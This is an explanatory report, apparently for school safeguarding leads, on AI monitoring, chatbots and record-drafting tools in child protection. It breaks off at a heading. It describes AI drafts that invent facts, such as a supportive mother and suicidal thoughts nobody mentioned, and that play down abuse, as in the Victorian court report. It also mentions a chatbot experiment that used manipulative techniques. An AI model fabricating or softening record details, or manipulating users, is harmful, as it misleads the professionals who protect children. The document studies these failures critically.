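Monitoring software may capture what a child types to a chatbot, as it does other typing, and pass it to the DSL. The files that the Vancouver district released by mistake included excerpts from role-play sessions with AI chatbots. If Callum uses a chatbot on his own phone and account, the school will usually not see the conversation.

Some school chatbots can alert staff directly. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a chatbot called Alongside, in which a model screens everything pupils write for signs of self-harm, suicidal or homicidal thoughts, abuse or harassment. If the model detects a possible risk, the chatbot asks the pupil whether they are at risk of serious harm. A pupil who answers yes picks from a short list of reasons. If the pupil confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks how severe it is, gives a hotline number and helps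 to write a safety plan, while school staff receive an automatic email and text message. If the pupil answers no, one of the company's clinical staff reads the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm.

This procedure is more careful than many. It gives the pupil a chance to correct a misunderstanding, and a person reads the chat even when the pupil denies the risk. But it works better for a clear statement about self-harm than for the kind of remark a child like Callum might make. If he writes that he makes his sister's breakfast because Mum isn't getting up, the model may not detect any of the dangers it screens for. If it does ask him whether he is at risk of serious harm, he may say no because he thinks he is fine or is afraid of getting his mother into trouble. A company employee who has never met him then has up to a day to decide whether his answer is enough to rule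 out a concern. A teacher who heard the same remark should tell the DSL straight away, even if Callum didn't want them to.

Schools don't always choose the chatbots that pupils can use. In December 2026, parents from eight American states sued to have Gemini removed from Google's education products, as Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) reports. The month before, protesters had objected to a Google policy that required schools to enable features such as Gemini if they wanted its search engine. Pupils may therefore already be using a chatbot when a DSL has to find out where their disclosures to it go.

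Pupils also need to know who can read what they write. When schools in Durham, North Carolina, were trying out the monitoring software Gaggle, a teacher promised a pupil that an assignment about mental health would be confidential. Gaggle then alerted school officials to something private that the pupil had written. Neither the teacher nor the class had known about the software. The school board voted to stop using it in 2023, although most staff surveyed had found it helpful. A chatbot that seems private can give pupils the same false impression, even if no one has promised them confidentiality.

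### Who chooses the children the DSL hears about

Suppose Callum's school has the strictest possible rule, that only the DSL may decide whether a child is at risk. At 10pm, the software flags his search and grades it as moderate. At 10:04pm, one of the supplier's moderators looks at the screenshot, thinks the search is probably about a mother who sleeps heavily, and dismisses the alert.

The moderator has judged that Callum is not at risk, which is a safeguarding decision in the ordinary sense. She made it without knowing about his nine late marks, his unwashed shirt or what he told his geography teacher. If the model had rated the search slightly lower, no person would have looked at it, and whoever set the sensitivity months earlier, without having heard of Callum, would in effect have made the decision. The school's rule covers neither situation, because it applies only once a case reaches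 the DSL.

Monitoring adds to what teachers notice as long as the adults behave as they did before the school bought the software, but they may not. If they become less watchful, Callum could be worse off when a moderator dismisses a flagged search than he would be in a school without the software, even though that school would not have known about the search either. The students in Skitka's experiment missed far more events when they had an aid that usually announced them, and a tutor who is used to a reliable dashboard may similarly wait for it to confirm a worry. False alarms also take up staff time. If the DSL spends 19 hours on 38 alerts, 15 of those hours go on false alarms, and she cannot use them to follow up a note from the geography teacher.

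The software is also more likely to flag some children than others. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that pupils whose only device comes from the school are monitored more heavily than those who also have their own, and that biased models may flag some minorities more often. The software also has more to analyse from a pupil who writes a lot than from one who has gone quiet. Teachers may overlook children too, such as a polite pupil with good marks whose late-night writing the software would flag. But the DSL can ask a colleague why he didn't mention a pupil, whereas she can ask a supplier only if she knows which pupils the software didn't flag.

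If an inspector asked about the 38 alerts, Callum's designated safeguarding lead could explain each of her decisions. She could not explain why the moderator dismissed the search at 10:04, because nobody had told her about it.

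## Language models that draft, summarise or assess child protection records

The designated safeguarding lead (DSL) never sees a case if a supplier's moderator dismisses the alert. A language model that drafts or summarises records affects the cases she does see, and what the people who handle them later believe about them. The model makes no formal decisions, but a social worker with one working day to respond to a referral has little to go on except the wording, and often can't tell which sentences came from somebody who met the child.

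### How a draft can change a case

Suppose Callum's DSL talks to him for twenty minutes and types four notes: "Mum not up again. C does sister's breakfast most days. Says he's used to it. Asked me not to ring home." She asks a chatbot to turn them into a proper record. It writes that Callum enjoys helping with his sister's morning routine while his mother rests, that he is a resilient and caring young person, and that his mother knows about the conversation and is supportive.

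The draft omits his request not to ring home, which may be the most worrying thing he said. It changes "used to it" into enjoyment and adds a judgement about his resilience that nobody made. The last detail is invented, because nobody has spoken to his mother.

If the DSL reads the draft straight away, she will probably catch what the model invented. She may leave "resilient" in because it sounds kind and she thinks well of the boy. The social worker who receives the referral has no notes to compare it with, so she sees the DSL's name and takes "resilient" as the impression of an experienced adult who sat with him. The Department for Education wants records to separate observation from opinion, but this opinion came from a language model rather than from any person.

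People also distort what they pass on, as they did in the cases behind the inquiries that Munro analysed. But a language model's mistakes can be harder to spot than those in a garbled phone message, because they come in complete, confidently worded paragraphs.

### A court report in Victoria

The best-documented example is in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator for the Australian state of Victoria. The worker worked for the state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, which runs child protection there.

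The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, though not against the child. The Children's Court had already made interim orders removing the child from their care. In about September 2023, the worker used ChatGPT to help write a Protection Application Report, which the court uses to decide whether a child needs protection and what order to make.

One part of the report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later part listed the same doll among the parents' strengths, as an example of providing "age-appropriate toys". The report also called violent sexual behaviour "alleged misconduct" and credited the parents with care and support. The department told OVIC that playing down the danger in this way could have led child protection staff to do too little to stop the harm.

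The worker said they had used ChatGPT to save time and make their work look more professional, for example by turning dot points into full paragraphs. They said they checked and edited what it produced. The team manager then reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department read the report, thought the language was odd and the risk assessment inadequate, and suspected it had been written with ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

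The worker and the manager both approved a document that contradicted itself about one of the most serious facts in it. The manager may have trusted the worker, or may have read quickly because the child was already out of the home. Today's models are much stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023 and would probably be less likely to praise the doll. But a better model does not make people read more carefully, and this error reached the court because both the worker and the manager missed it.

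The worker denied giving ChatGPT personal information. OVIC concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names. Colleagues reported seeing the worker type in clients' names when demonstrating the tool, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed every identifying detail and then added them all back. The mother, the father and the child's carer variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when they learned that OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, now held their information.

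### How many staff use AI without their employer knowing

The department reviewed 796 cases the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. The signs included American spelling, unusual terms and very positive descriptions of families. One suspect passage about a dirty home included the phrase "mildew creeping up the walls". A social worker may have seen that mildew, or a language model may have added it because it is a common detail in stories about untidy homes.

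The figure of 100 is uncertain because reviewers found it hard to tell AI text from poor work by people, and sometimes disagreed. None of the other cases seemed to understate the risk to a child as badly as the court report. But if senior child protection staff who were looking for AI text could not reliably identify it, a DSL reading an ordinary referral or report probably can't either.

Computer logs showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the department's workforce, visited the ChatGPT website on work devices between July and December 2023. The logs could not show what they typed. The department's chief information officer emailed these employees to ask for examples of constructive and safe use, and ten replied. Colleagues in the worker's team had known for at least three or four months that the worker used ChatGPT.

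None of these figures measures how many DSLs or teachers use AI for records or referrals, and some of the 13% may only have wanted a translation. But ten replies from nearly 900 people are a good reason to treat any staff survey on this with caution. A teacher who has pasted a concern form into a personal account has good reason not to admit it, especially at a school that bans AI-written safeguarding records.

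Use of approved tools is easier to count than use of unapproved ones. In Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council area, about 300 of the 1,100 social work staff trained to use a transcription tool use it regularly. Many care providers in England can't afford customised AI, according to *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*. Some of their staff may use a free chatbot instead, which the employer can't monitor.

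### What the Victorian regulator ordered

OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles by failing to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate or secure. The department cited its general technology policy, online privacy training and some briefings for managers. None of these gave ordinary staff clear rules about ChatGPT. The department issued AI guidance in October 2023, after the worker wrote the report, but OVIC concluded that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone".

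In September 2024 the regulator ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use online AI text tools for their work. The department also had to block ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grammarly and ten other tools, look for new ones to block, and prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. It had to keep the blocks in place from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026 and submit four progress reports. Failing to comply was a criminal offence. The order is stricter than any of the school policies, which mostly rely on staff to follow the rules. But it did not cover AI features in common search engines, and a block on an employer's network cannot stop staff from using their own phones.

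The department accepted both breaches but called the case an isolated incident. It also claimed that OVIC had not found any staff using AI to write content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had. A member of the state parliament questioned the children's minister about the case in October 2024 (Parliament of Victoria, *Child protection*, 2024).

OVIC was willing to relax the order if language models became better at understanding context or the department improved its controls, but only with very strong evidence from the department. The blocking requirement has now expired, and it is not publicly clear whether the department has kept the blocks.

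### Transcription tools in British social care

Many British councils have taken the opposite approach and bought AI tools for their social workers. The best known, Magic Notes, records a meeting and produces a transcript, a summary and suggested actions. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that 85 UK councils use it. Social Enterprise UK's *Member updates* reports that 65,000 practitioners use it in more than 200 organisations, including some outside social care. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) reports that the government is also turning its own pilot tool, Local Transcribe, into a full service, beginning with housing officers.

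Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, compares Magic Notes to a Dictaphone and a typist in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, CELCIS's transcript of a Scottish webinar. The comparison fits the tool's transcripts, but a typist would not normally choose what goes into a summary or propose what to do next. If the tool suggests "monitor attendance" and "review in six weeks" after a meeting about Callum, the DSL has a tidy plan in front of her before she has asked whether he needs a referral.

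The reported time savings are large. In Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*, practitioners in a pilot with 20 children's social care staff reported saving around 11 hours a week each. Dumfries and Galloway found savings of up to nine hours a week in its adult protection team. In the Local Government Association's *Using AI in Adult Social Care administration*, the London borough of Kingston reports that the tool cut note-taking in staff supervision meetings by about 75%.

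These results are too large and consistent to dismiss, although they come from councils that had chosen the tool and at least some rely on staff estimates. But they measure time and do not show whether the records are more accurate or whether children get better help. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, studied a trial with 91 adult care staff in three English councils in 2024. Community Care reports that staff said Magic Notes improved their direct work with people, but they also complained of inaccuracies and assumptions that sometimes took a long time to correct.

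Kingston also found that the tool had limits for people with low verbal skills. A school would face a similar problem with a child who answers a question by shrugging or going quiet. That response may matter more than anything else in the conversation, but a transcript will show it only if the adult describes it aloud or adds it later.

### What social workers do with the drafts

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, interviewed 39 people about these tools, mostly social workers in adult and children's services in England and Scotland. When the study came out, the institute's Imogen Parker warned in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) of potentially serious consequences if people do not review the output properly.

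Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, described the findings at the CELCIS webinar. Most of the social workers saved time, from a few minutes here and there to half the time they spent on documents. Some could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings with children because they weren't looking at a laptop.

They had also found serious errors. One social worker's draft recorded suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, which she or he removed before the draft reached the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong people's names, or included details about the weather and pets when the important point was that a child's parents were having distressing arguments. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

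Employers and suppliers expected social workers to catch such errors, but there was little agreement on how. Some social workers checked every line and saved no time. Others skimmed the draft for two minutes and pasted it into the official record. No one reported leaving errors in their own records, but some worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' records.

Both beliefs can be honest. If 200 social workers each file ten AI-drafted notes a week, one draft in 100 contains a serious invention, and staff catch three-quarters of these, each social worker will get a draft containing a serious invention about once every ten weeks and miss one about once every forty. That may feel like a good record to each of them, but together they will put five serious inventions into official files every week.

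The social worker usually takes responsibility for any error that gets through. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that staff could face "professional or legal repercussions". This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, especially if an employer buys the tool to save time and then expects staff to spend that time checking its output. But a social worker who skims a draft for two minutes has also made a choice, and I don't think the supplier should take all the blame.

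Some councils ban these tools in statutory work, and some police forces ban them in meetings between officers, social workers and children. A child may also dislike being recorded, particularly if they remember a police interview. If the DSL puts a phone on the table to record Callum, he may leave out the part about his mother.

Members of the public care a great deal about whether social workers check AI notes. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) asked English carers to read one of three versions of a social care assessment. The social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Carers who read the third version had a much worse opinion of the process. Carers rated the checked AI version above handwritten notes for transparency and for gathering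 enough information for a fair decision, but below them for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case.

The carers judged a description in which somebody had checked the summary, but they could not know whether the check was an hour of careful reading or a two-minute skim. A school that reassures parents in the same words should be able to tell them how thorough the check is.

### The same person with a different gender

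A careful reader can correct a false name in a summary but can't detect some other faults by reading one summary alone. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took care records for 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each with the person's gender changed. Language models then summarised both versions. Since only the gender differed, any consistent difference between the summaries of men and women had to come from the model.

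Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure, and Google's Gemma showed the most. Gemma's summaries of men's records focused more on physical and mental health and used more direct language, while its summaries of women's records more often played down the women's needs. A social worker who read one of these summaries would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because she would not have seen the other version.

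The research concerned older adults, and both models date from 2024, so the results do not show how a current model would summarise a child's file. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the test with newer models. But the method would work well for schools. A supplier could change Callum's gender to female in a test file and check whether the summary still describes making breakfast every morning as a concern or instead as ordinary help around the house.

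Rickman's results also show why a school should ask which model its product uses. Two models from the same year behaved quite differently when given the same records, and a supplier may switch models in an update without the DSL noticing.

### Tests on child protection notes

Language models do well at finding clearly defined facts in child protection notes. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) tested whether a fairly small model, which an agency can run on its own computers, could identify the kinds of drugs or alcohol described in investigation records from the American Midwest. For five categories, including alcohol, cannabis and opioids, the model agreed almost perfectly with the comparison method, with kappa scores of 0.94 to 1.00 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

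When the model classified about 15,000 records a second time, it gave the same answer 92.1% to 99.1% of the time, depending on the category. At the lower figure, about one record in 13 received a different answer. A researcher estimating how often alcohol appears in an agency's cases could accept that, and *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives* recommends language models partly for this sort of large-scale work. A DSL would find that inconsistency harder to accept in a single child's file, because she has no other records to even out the mistakes.

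Identifying a drug is also much easier than judging a risk. A note about a mother's drinking can describe a glass of wine with dinner or a child finding her unconscious. Both belong in the alcohol category, but only the second is likely to need an immediate referral.

Models have done less well at judging what matters. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports on research with a large Canadian child welfare agency, using families' service plans, which set out goals, and caseworkers' day-to-day notes. Language models could help trace how themes developed over a case. But they could not correctly identify which notes contained information about the family's goals, and they had more difficulty with complex cases. The researchers concluded that this task requires professional discretion, and that models should assist caseworkers but not replace their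 decisions.

A model could miss indirect evidence of progress. If one of the goals for Callum's family is a settled morning routine, a note that he "arrived at 8.35 with wet hair, laughing" may be the best evidence of progress in the file, although it mentions neither his mother nor a routine. A caseworker who knows the family would recognise this at once. A stronger model might also identify it, so the Canadian result may not hold for later models.

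Comparing models with people is difficult because people disagree with each other. For *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2024), two people without specialist training read the same 500 police reports and marked signs of four kinds of vulnerability. They disagreed about substance misuse in 118 reports (23.6%) and about mental ill health in 49 (9.8%). The research team then settled each disagreement to create a single set of "correct" answers. A model that differed from those answers in a tenth of cases might therefore be no worse than a second person. An agreement figure also doesn't show whether a model tends to miss risks or exaggerate them, which a DSL would need to know.

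An earlier test, *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, came closer to what a DSL might ask a chatbot. It gave 180 short accounts of substance misuse, self-harm and domestic violence to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and asked them to identify any risk, rate its severity and pick out protective factors. The questions are more useful to schools today than the models' scores, because both models are now very old by the standards of the field and the accounts were not child protection cases.

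Researchers could ask a current model and a group of DSLs the same questions about complete cases like Callum's. There is very little evidence of this kind. Until there is more, a DSL has good reason to use a model to find every mention of alcohol in a long file, but much less reason to ask it whether the child is safe.

### What the writer learns by writing

The best argument for AI drafting is that the people who protect children spend too little time with them. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), published by the Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers by their professional association. They worked an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 on computers and paperwork and 11 face to face with families. The paper also reports that a search tool in North Yorkshire cut the average time needed to find a child's safety plan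 from three minutes to ten seconds. This saving has almost no downside, because people learn little from searching for a document.

Time saved on writing may not go to families, though. Research in Practice expects much of it to go towards shorter working weeks. Suppose a social worker on a 37-hour contract works the average 45 hours and saves the 11 hours reported in Somerset. If she starts going home on time, only 3 of those hours are left for families, so a council should not promise them all 11. The shorter week is still worth having, because an exhausted social worker is unlikely to be good at checking a draft or listening to a child.

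Some of the work also changes from writing to checking. Research on other office jobs, cited by Research in Practice, suggests that AI raises productivity most for less skilled and less experienced workers. A new deputy DSL might therefore save the most time, but they also have the most to learn from working out, in their own words, why one case meets the threshold for a referral and another doesn't.

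Using ChatGPT to turn dot points into paragraphs, as the Victorian worker did, can take part of the judgement away from the person writing the record. Dot points can list facts without connecting them, but whoever writes a paragraph has to decide whether Callum is late *because* he makes breakfast, and whether his mother's illness explains the unwashed shirt or is only one possible explanation. Those connections are a large part of the safeguarding judgement. If the model supplies them, the DSL has to notice that the paragraph contains a judgement before she can disagree with it.

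The case for transcription is stronger, at least where a child is comfortable with it. Morgan said some staff used to spend 30% to 40% of complex meetings taking notes by hand. A DSL who doesn't have to write while Callum talks can look at him and ask better follow-up questions, and the transcript preserves his words if it is accurate. She can then write the reasons for her decision herself, which usually takes a few minutes.

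Those minutes can change the decision. She might begin, "Callum can safely go home tonight because", and realise that she doesn't know whether any other adult will be there. She would then ring his sister's school or ask Callum before going further. A language model with the same notes might complete the sentence by mentioning his supportive mother, and the DSL might never check.

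## Procedures meant to keep the human decision independent

Schools could ask a designated safeguarding lead (DSL) to write down her own view before she opens an AI summary, so that she has something to compare it with. This is one of several measures that could stop her from simply following the software. Some of them reduce over-reliance on wrong advice, but they can also make people reject good advice. The evidence comes mostly from medicine and online experiments.

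| Measure | Main support for it |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Experiments in medicine, and observation of child protection teams in Colorado |
| Prompts that force reflection | Online experiments with members of the public |
| Explanations and confidence figures | Online and medical experiments, with mixed results |
| Practice with deliberate errors | A recommendation in a medical review |
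| A second reader who has not seen the output | Ordinary practice in breast screening |
| A reason for agreeing as well as for overriding | Reasoning about incentives |
| Sampling cases that produced no alert | Statistics |
| Tracking override rates | Figures from child protection agencies, which are hard to interpret |

### Recording a judgement first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's conclusions together with the X-ray. The others made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the AI's conclusions and could revise their diagnosis. This second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer.

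They also rarely changed their first diagnosis and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A DSL could also become attached to a view because she has written it down, and Munro's inquiries criticised professionals for that kind of stubbornness. But seeing the AI's conclusions early had little influence on the radiologists when a finding threatened the animal's life.

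Bad advice can still mislead people who write down their own answer first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants answered before and after they saw AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so a new deputy may need more protection than an experienced DSL.

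*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts moved about halfway from their independent estimates towards the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate. Experts can choose a number between two estimates, but a safeguarding decision has no sensible midpoint. A DSL who leans towards a referral and then reads "no further action" might choose Family Help because it lies between the two, rather than because it suits the family.

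The child protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, formed their own view before they saw the risk score, but then made very little use of the score. A school could try to keep the DSL's judgement independent and still benefit from the software by separating facts from advice. The DSL would first use the software to find old entries in Callum's file, then write down her own judgement, and only then look at any label or recommendation.

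### Prompts that force reflection

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that interrupt a person's first reaction and make them think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such measures online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

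| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion shown after a forcing measure | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | No suggestion to follow | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without any AI still did much better. Over all the questions, participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with the AI but no forcing, and 42% with no AI. Forcing therefore changed which mistakes people made more than it changed the number of mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing makes people rely less on the AI's correct predictions.

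This is a reason for schools to use forcing selectively. A prompt that makes the DSL doubt a correct "no further action" may lead to one unnecessary conversation with a pupil, but a prompt that makes her doubt a correct alert may leave a child without help. It would make sense to show the prompt before she closes a case, but not before she starts a referral.

A later experiment was less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports on 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative techniques to steer their choices. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut the share of the chatbot's recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit over having no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers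 suggest, but did not test, that writing the reply took attention away from the chatbot's message. They also cite an experiment on mental health emergencies in which forcing failed to reduce the effect of a biased AI.

These tests involved meals and hotels, and a DSL presumably cares more about a child than the online participants cared about their tasks. But DSLs are also busier, and people tend to dislike the measures that work best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found them frustrating or cumbersome. If a prompt appears forty times a week, staff will probably get into the habit of typing "considered" and moving on.

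### Explanations, confidence figures and wording

Explanations may not prevent blind trust in AI, though suppliers often present them as the remedy. In Buçinca's experiment, the participants who got only 8% of answers right had been shown an explanation. One group also saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was low, and did not do significantly better. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate the models' accuracy.

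Explanations can help when they make the answer easy to check. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a diagram and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than partial ones, and partial ones did better than none. A link to page 31 of Callum's file would make the answer easy for a designated safeguarding lead to check, but a fluent paragraph on why his family seems low risk would not.

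The wording of an AI tool's output also affects how independent the human decision is. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system flagged a feature of the case without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

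This is one of the more useful results for schools because changing a setting is much easier than changing a habit. A tool could show "nine late marks since September" without adding "low concern" or "refer", though the designated safeguarding lead would still need the original file.

Warnings may help a little. In three experiments set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute found that telling people about AI errors reduced the influence of a biased AI, especially when the message emphasised the risk of error (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*). "Wrong in 1 summary out of 20" may therefore be a better notice than "95% accurate". But Skitka's students relied too much on their aid even though they had been warned about it.

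### Practice with wrong advice

Professional experience alone is not enough protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

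A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends training clinicians with simulations in which the AI is deliberately wrong. A school could do the same with invented files. The trainer might give the DSL ten summaries without telling her how many are faulty. Some would omit a disclosure, invent a supportive parent or exaggerate a minor worry. Nobody should plant errors in a real child's file, because somebody might act on them.

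The exercise would show her what the tool's mistakes look like, which ordinary safeguarding courses may not do. It would measure her skill only roughly, because if three summaries are faulty and she catches such faults half the time, she would still catch all three about one time in eight. The school would need to repeat the exercise with new cases, particularly after the supplier updates the model.

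### A second reader

In breast screening, two radiologists typically read each mammogram independently, and somebody settles any disagreement. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, changed this arrangement to see how the second reader treats an earlier opinion. Four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women after seeing marks made by either an AI or another radiologist, producing 1,760 double readings.

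When the first reader was wrong, the second reader was about twice as likely to reach a correct decision if the first was an AI. Telling second readers whether the first reader was a human or an AI raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. This suggests that schools should always label AI output. But the second readers dismissed 13 correct findings by the AI, and they found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader, human or AI, had missed. They were better at removing false alarms, correcting 193 of 394.

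A second reader who can see the first opinion is therefore a limited safeguard against a miss. The experiment did not test a second reader who works blind, which is what the usual screening arrangement is meant to provide. In a school, the deputy would read the original notes without seeing the AI summary or hearing the DSL's view, then write down what she would do. Allegheny's supervisors, who must approve some overrides, do not work blind.

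A small primary school cannot have a second reader for every concern. A second reader is most useful for cases that the DSL is about to close on AI advice, because a social worker will still review any case that is referred. Two schools could also read anonymised cases for each other, though removing names may not be enough to hide a child's identity when both schools serve the same few streets.

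### Reasons for agreeing

Many forms ask staff to explain why they disagreed with a system but let them agree with one click. That makes agreeing easier, even when the advice is poor. A school can remove this difference by asking staff for a reason whether they agree or disagree.

Written replies had a poor result in *AI Watchdog*, which suggests that people can write something without thinking harder. A better rule might require the reason to include a fact from the child or the original record. For example, "Agree, because his mother had flu and went back to work on Monday" gives a reviewer something to check, while "Agree, low concern" only repeats the label.

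### Override rates and the cases nobody sees

A school that logs every agreement and override can calculate an override rate, the share of AI recommendations that staff reject. Schools may be tempted to report this rate to governors because it looks like a measure of independence. If two schools each receive 200 recommendations in a year and each DSL overrides 4, both have an override rate of 2%.

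| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 4 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 36 |

The override rate, meaning the share of the tool's advice that the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) rejects, does not by itself show how carefully the DSL checks that advice, because it depends on both how often the tool is wrong and how often the DSL notices. A low rate can result from a good tool and a watchful DSL, or from a poor tool and a DSL who accepts nearly everything. A DSL who rejects a third of the advice may be correcting a bad tool or ignoring a good one.

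Telling the schools apart requires reviewing cases in which the DSL agreed with the AI. If a trained colleague rereads 40 of the 196 accepted recommendations without seeing the AI's advice, she can expect to find no mistakes in School A and about 7 in School B. She should also reread some overrides and check what later happened to the children, because her own judgement can be wrong too. The school should then investigate large changes in the override rate, such as a fall from 10% to 1% in a year when the supplier has not changed the software.

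Finding no mistakes in a sample of cases is less reassuring than people expect. Suppose the software recommends "no further action" 400 times in a year, and a colleague rereads 60 of those cases at random and finds nothing wrong. At the usual 95% level of confidence, there could still be up to about 18 mistakes among the 400.

Sampling pupils who produced no alert is harder still. In the earlier example of a school with 1,000 pupils, the software raised 38 alerts and missed two pupils at serious risk. A random check of 50 of the other 962 pupils would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Staff would also have to read what dozens of children had typed, despite having no reason to suspect a problem.

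At the end of each term, the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) can list the children whom teachers, friends or parents were worried about and check whether the monitoring software had flagged them. If it flagged 5 of the 12 pupils on the list, staff have a concrete reason not to be reassured by an absence of alerts. This check leaves out children whom nobody noticed, and some of the 12 may never have typed anything relevant. The school can also ask its supplier for a sample of the alerts that moderators dismissed.

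### Time, authority and skill

All of these measures take time from someone who may have little to spare. If a careful review takes 45 minutes, five a week take nearly four hours. A 2026 survey by the education company Tes found that 55% of DSLs described their workload as challenging or unsustainable, 56% lacked protected time for strategic safeguarding work and only 30% had regular structured supervision, according to Education Business' *78% of teachers say data helps them spot safeguarding risks*. The UK findings draw on more than 2,000 educators, according to Tes' *Safeguarding sofa sessions*, but not all of them were DSLs.

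In the same survey, 61% of respondents believed that better analytical tools would allow earlier action, and they may well be right. But the schools that most need a time-saving tool will often be the least able to check it.

Lack of authority is a problem for deputies in particular. Safeguarding Network's *Supervision Report March 2026* (2026) describes schools where deputies do much of the daily safeguarding work but have to ask senior colleagues for approval. Safeguarding Network sells supervision, so it has an interest in reporting a need for it, but its supervisors worked with more than 5,000 DSLs and deputies in 2025. A deputy who reviews AI recommendations carefully but cannot reject one without permission may still fail the Information Commissioner's Office's draft test of meaningful involvement.

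Nobody has to pass a particular course to become a DSL. Heather Fowler, who directs safeguarding at an academy trust, told Tes that the lack of a recognised qualification was "baffling". Training is compulsory in practice but, as Law points out, unregulated. In September 2026, the Confederation of School Trusts and the National Association of Academy Safeguarding Advisors published the new competency framework for all schools, not only academies. A school that adopts it could also test whether the DSL can name the records her AI tool does not read.

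Governors can act on all three conditions. Samira Sadeghi of the Confederation of School Trusts argues in Schools Week's *AI is not primarily a technology issue. It’s a governance issue* (2026) that boards need not be experts but must make sure AI is safe, ethical and accountable. LGfL's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) suggests that governors scrutinise data from the DSL and that the lead safeguarding governor review how staff and pupils use AI.

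Governors will learn very little from the number of alerts and overrides alone. They would learn more by asking how many accepted recommendations somebody reread, how many turned out to be wrong, and how many hours a week the designated safeguarding lead has for this work. If the lead has no time for it, the governors should provide that time or stop paying for the tool.

### An alert about a 13-year-old

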